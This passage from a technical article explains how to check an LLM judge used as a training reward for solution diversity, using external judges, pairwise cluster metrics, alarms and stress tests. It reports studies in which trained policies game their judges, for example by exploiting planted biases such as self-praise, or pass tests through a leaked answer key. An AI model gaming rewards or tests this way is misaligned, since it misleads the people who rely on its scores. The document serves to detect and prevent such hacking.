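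A shared preference for Qwen text is a less likely explanation for the gap. The policy and its training judge both come from the Qwen family, but the Qwen judge counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 before training. A judge could also prefer Qwen answers without counting more approaches in them.

Since people have labelled only solutions from base models, 38% is the loss by GPT-5.2's count, with an unknown error in either direction.

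## How can a training judge be checked against external judges?

A developer can compare a training judge with external judges and with people before training, at saved checkpoints, and after training. Human labels on the trained policy's own outputs matter most, because a judge that was accurate on the base model's outputs may not be accurate on later ones. The procedure goes like this:

1. Before training, have the training judge, at least two external judges and several people score the same outputs.
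2. Save checkpoints during training, most of them early, and have external judges from other model families score each one.
3. Track how far the judge gap has moved since the start, and compare it with a run that has no judge in its reward.
4. Pause the run if the gap moves further than it normally would, and read the outputs.
5. At the end, have people label fresh outputs from the final policy, and use their labels to correct the judges' scores.

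Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, mainly with judges of quality. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure on a diversity reward.

### Set a baseline before training

The test should leave out any outputs that the developer used while writing the judge's instructions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched the reference score exactly for 80% of them. With the same instructions, it did so for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

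The full set includes the original 15 directories, so the judge did even worse on new code than on the full set. If it again matched 12 of the 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop in agreement may come from the labels, because engineers scored only the original 15 directories and a model tuned to their scores labelled the rest.

Wahi also describes a failure in the scoring code. An automatic optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began to write text that the code couldn't read. The code silently recorded a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions. A diversity reward could fail in a similar way if the code treated an unreadable grouping as eight separate clusters, because every rollout would then earn the full bonus. Developers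 should therefore count the judge's unreadable responses and give rollouts no bonus for them.

It also helps to deliberately include cases where a good result is suspicious. One of Wahi's test suites accidentally contained a case that no honest analysis could pass. Agents that had found a stored answer key passed all 47 cases, including that one, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the key.

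For a diversity judge, the planted cases could be problems with only one sensible approach. If the training judge's count rose on those problems during training, the judge would probably be counting superficial changes. This stage is also the time for an exposure audit, which estimates how often the starting policy already produces text that misleads the judge.

### Compare clusters pair by pair

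Two judges can count the same number of approaches and still disagree about which solutions belong together. Suppose people sort six solutions into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and a judge sorts them into {A, B, D} and {C, E, F}. Both groupings have two clusters of three, so any coverage score will be the same for both, even though the judge put C and D in the wrong clusters.

Comparing pairs of solutions reveals the difference. Six solutions make 15 pairs, and for each pair one can ask whether people and the judge put both solutions in the same cluster. This gives two useful measures:

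- **Precision:** of the pairs that the judge puts together, the share that people also put together. Merging different approaches lowers it.
- **Recall:** of the pairs that people put together, the share that the judge also puts together. Splitting one approach lowers it.

In the example, people and the judge each put six pairs together, but only two of those pairs, AB and EF, are the same. Precision and recall are both 2/6, or 33%.

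The adjusted Rand index combines both kinds of error into one number and allows for chance. If people put H pairs together, the judge puts J together, S pairs are in both sets and there are T pairs in all, then chance alone would produce an overlap of E = HJ/T. The index is:

(S − E) / ((H + J)/2 − E)

Identical clusterings score 1, and clusterings that agree no more than chance score about 0. Here E is 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4, so the index is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4), or −0.11. The table compares this judge with two others:

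| Judge's clusters | Number | Precision | Recall | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, D} {C, E, F} | 2 | 33% | 33% | −0.11 |
| {A, B, C} {D, E} {F} | 3 | 100% | 67% | 0.71 |
| {A, B, C, D, E, F} | 1 | 40% | 100% | 0 |

The judge with the correct count has the worst clusters. The judge that finds three approaches makes only one mistake, separating F from D and E.

Recall is the most important measure for a training judge, because the diversity bonus rewards splits, while precision matters most for an external judge that may be merging too much.

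However, precision also depends on what fraction of pairs share an approach. If a judge correctly labels 90% of same-approach pairs and 80% of different-approach pairs, its precision is 82% when half of all pairs share an approach and 95% when four fifths do. The judge's precision will therefore rise as the policy loses diversity, even if the judge gets no better at telling approaches apart. Reporting specificity, the share of different-approach pairs that the judge labels correctly, avoids this problem.

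The adjusted Rand index has a similar weakness. When people put every solution in one cluster, the index is 0 for any judge that splits them at all, so a small error scores the same as a large one. This would happen more often as a policy narrows to a single approach.

Researchers can also compare two judges' clusterings with each other, pair by pair, without human labels. A problem with 64 solutions has 2,016 pairs. Lee and colleagues had both judges return the solutions in each cluster, but compared the judges only by coverage.

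### How many labels are enough?

If a judge matches people on 85% of n pairs, the standard error of that figure is √(0.85 × 0.15 / n). For the 80 pairs in Lee and colleagues' check, this is about 4 percentage points, so the judge's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 80 pairs came from only 20 problems and some problems are harder to judge than others. If results for pairs from the same problem had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 5 points. Labelling one pair from each of many problems gives more information than labelling several pairs from each of a few.

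Detecting a change in a judge's agreement with people takes more labels than estimating that agreement once. Suppose agreement falls from 85% on the base model's solutions to 75% on the trained policy's. With 80 pairs from each policy, the difference has a standard error of 6.3 points, so a 10-point fall could easily look like noise. About 250 pairs from each would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

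A developer can estimate how often each judge errs by labeling a random sample of pairs. The developer can then label extra pairs on which the two judges disagree and analyze them separately, since these pairs leave out every mistake that both judges make and so can't show either judge's overall error rate.

### Follow the change in the gap

The size of the gap can be misleading without its sign. In the Sqrt run, the gap went from +0.27 to −0.23, a change of 0.50, but an alarm that ignored the sign would have registered a slight improvement.

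Judges also use scales differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) had judges rate signs of reward hacking from 0 to 10. It set a separate threshold for each judge in each environment because the judges' scores fell on different parts of the scale.

The reversal in the Sqrt run came within the first few steps, so a first checkpoint at step 25 would have missed it. Saving the policy at steps 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 would capture the early change and the later trend. Every judge should sort the same solutions at each checkpoint, so that chance differences between samples don't create a gap between the judges' results.

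Lee and colleagues paid roughly $7 to have GPT-5.2 sort one policy's solutions. At that price, scoring the base model and seven checkpoints would cost about $56. Adding a second external judge at a similar price and a plain GRPO run for comparison would bring the total to a little over $200. Selecting the problems would cost extra; Lee and colleagues spent about $110 choosing theirs from the 7,500 in MATH.

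### When to stop a run

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tested an alarm based on the correlation between a judge's scores and people's. The alarm goes off when the correlation drops by more than the average change in an initial calibration period plus two standard deviations. In one set of runs on summaries, the correlation for a GPT-4 judge fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the alarm went off at the fourth. Across all the experiments, the alarm typically went off three checkpoints before people began to prefer the alternative over the trained model's outputs.

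Someone has to keep rating outputs to keep the correlation up to date, although the paper describes the system as needing no human labels after calibration. The judge gap takes fewer resources to monitor continuously, and human ratings can be used to follow up an alarm.

For a diversity reward, the developer could do a few plain GRPO runs with different seeds to see how much the gap normally changes by each checkpoint. They could then pause the judge-bonus run if its gap moves more than two standard deviations beyond the normal change. A single such reading isn't strong evidence. If each of ten checkpoints had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 22% of runs with no real problem would have at least one. Waiting for two in a row would make false alarms much rarer but would also delay true ones.

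During a pause, people can read solutions that one judge separates and the other groups together. The run should stop if they find that the training judge has begun to split solutions with the same approach more often than before. It should also stop if external judges count fewer approaches than under plain GRPO at the same step and human readers confirm the count, because the bonus then isn't working. In either case, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the gap between the judges changed and revise the reward.

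The human reading is still worth doing when the gap between the judges is steady, because the judges can miss the same problems. For mathematics, a hidden answer check can guard against a loss of accuracy, but it can't detect when solutions use fewer approaches.

### Planted biases

Nobody knows all of a judge's flaws, so it is hard to say whether an alarm went off at the right time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore plants known flaws. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer normally and another looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is the normal score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present.

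The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. They tested four features on each dataset: particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed layout. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The researchers counted exploitation as having started when the gap between the two rewards was widening and a growing share of high-scoring answers had the feature. By this rule, it started between steps 68 and 478.

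In both datasets, exploitation began earlier for features that were more common in good answers. In the instruction runs, for example, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in poor ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and its exploitation began at step 478. There were only six runs, but the pattern makes sense because training on quality already reinforces whatever good answers tend to contain.

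CHERRL also shows that an external benchmark can fail to detect the problem. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests verifiable instructions, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that this evaluator favored some of the same patterns.

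They then tested whether an AI agent could use training logs to find when the exploitation began. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and measured how common the change was at different steps. The best version detected all six cases. Its estimates were within 16 steps of the reference in five of them and 82 steps late in the other. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

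The published comparison covers only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features are also easier to describe than a tendency to split approaches. Still, a log-reading agent could be useful for a diversity run, where no single solution looks wrong. It could look for features that now appear in about half of the solutions to each problem, the pattern the bonus favours.

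### Stress tests

A stress test changes an output and observes how the judge's score responds. The one by Akter and colleagues works like this:

1. Make five versions of the output with a different layout but the same content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points.
2. Make five versions with the same layout but different content, by paraphrasing the text or extracting its key information.
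3. Calculate the average loss of score for each set.
4. Divide the loss from changing the layout by the sum of the two losses. A result above 0.6 suggests that the score depends too much on layout.

In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. Its score fell by 0.08 when the layout was changed and by 0.15 when the content was changed. Dividing the layout loss by the sum of the two losses gives a result of 0.35. The judge gave a repetitive summary full of bullet points 8.2, but people gave it only 5.1. Its score fell by 0.31 with a different layout and rose by 0.12 with different content, so the result is about 1.6. This is well above the threshold, but it is also outside the range of 0 to 1 in which the paper says the result always lies.

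A system combining this test with the correlation alarm and a check for invalid reasoning had a reported precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% on 1,200 human-labelled examples from language models. People labelled about 17% of the examples as exploiting the judge. At that rate, the system would catch about 134 of the 171 exploits in 1,000 examples and wrongly flag about 47 other outputs.

These figures may be slightly too high. The paper gives the same two numbers for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of its eight combinations of task and judge. In another comparison on the same 1,200 examples, the full system has 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall.

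A stress test detects only flaws related to the feature it varies. Used alone, the layout test caught 76.4% of format-based exploits, but only 11.7% to 18.3% of those based on confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. The correlation alarm caught 67% to 71% of these other exploits. Running the full system increased computation by about 2.1%.

A test of this kind would be simple to build for diversity judges. A researcher could reword one correct solution seven times without changing the approach, then ask the judge to group all eight versions. The judge should put them in one cluster. If the researcher then replaces one version with a solution that people agree uses a different approach, the judge should find two clusters. Lee and colleagues used similar rewordings to test bigram and cosine distance, but they report no such test of either judge. The original solutions should come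 from the current policy so that the test covers its new writing habits.

### Why an old test expires

A judge can become less accurate even if no policy trains on its scores. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned judges on older models' answers to mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

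The best judge, based on Mistral-24B, chose correctly on 71.4% of the older models' answer pairs and 65.2% of the newer models'. All nine combinations of base model and training method scored lower on the newer answers, by about one to six percentage points. The newer answers were somewhat harder to judge in general, since Mistral-24B without fine-tuning also fell from 40.8% to 38.0%. But when the researchers fine-tuned the judge on newer answers instead, it reached 71.1% on them, so most of the loss was avoidable.

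This experiment compared different models, whereas a training judge scores one policy that keeps changing. Training also rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's mistakes, and none of the models in the experiment were rewarded this way. A training judge's accuracy could therefore decline faster than we would expect from these figures.

Testing a judge on questions from its training set can hide the decline. The judge trained on older answers scored 76.9% on new answers to those questions, compared with 71.4% on new questions. A test of a fine-tuned judge should therefore use questions outside its training set.

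### Correct the final scores

When people have measured how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a developer can correct its average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the usual correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan-Gladen formula. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts this share of all answers:

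p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If it accepts 60% of a model's answers, the share that is actually correct is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. In Zhou's experiment on school mathematics, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and nearly all correct ones before training. Afterwards, it accepted 92% of all answers. With the error rates from before training, the formula gives an accuracy of roughly 80%, but the policy was right 20% of the time. The estimate is too high because the formula counts the newly accepted wrong answers as correct.

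The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by J, so the mismatch has a larger effect when the judge is weak.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the effect of using one set of error rates to correct a judge's scores for two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's. Using the base model's error rates for a trained policy also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both.

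Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, the difference for both judges was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still made one of two practically equal models look clearly better.

Prediction-powered inference is usually safer. People label a sample of the current policy's outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is:

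people's average + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the labelled sample)

If people accept 52% of the labelled outputs, and the judge accepts 70% of the same outputs and 72% of the large sample, the estimate with λ = 1 is 54%. The version that Fiedler tested chooses λ to make the estimate as stable as possible. When the judge is uninformative, λ approaches 0, which leaves the human average. On the biology questions, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, so it doesn't fully correct for a very poor judge.

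The same idea could correct a coverage score. People and the judge would each sort the same 16 correct solutions to each of, say, 30 problems by approach. If people found 0.10 more approaches per problem on average than the judge, the developer would add 0.10 to the judge's average over all 150 problems. The sorted solutions must come from the final policy, because an adjustment that was right for the base model could have the wrong sign after training, just as the gap between the judges changed sign.

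### Which checks have researchers tried on diversity rewards?

The table shows how far researchers have applied these checks to diversity rewards and what each might cost:

| Check | Use with a diversity reward | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels before training | GPT-5.2 and Claude, on base models' solutions; none reported for the Qwen training judge | 160 labels for 80 pairs |
| External judge at checkpoints | GPT-5.2 in the Sqrt run | About $7 per checkpoint |
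| Second external judge | Claude, only on policies trained without the judge's bonus | Probably similar |
| Human review after training | Story writing and 20 AIME problems, but not the judge-bonus runs | About 60 hours for 250 pairs |
| Pair-by-pair comparison of two judges | None known | Almost nothing if the groupings are saved |
| Stress test | Rewordings for word overlap and embeddings, but not for a judge | A few sorting tasks per problem |
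| Planted bias | None known | At least one more training run |
| Correction with measured error rates | None known | The human labels above |

The 60 hours assume three annotators for each pair and five minutes per label. Exchanging the judges' roles or shuffling the bonuses would also need new training runs, and those experiments would test what causes a gap rather than how accurate either judge is.

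The pair-by-pair comparison is the natural first check for Lee and colleagues' policies, because it would require no further sorting if the researchers still have both judges' groupings.
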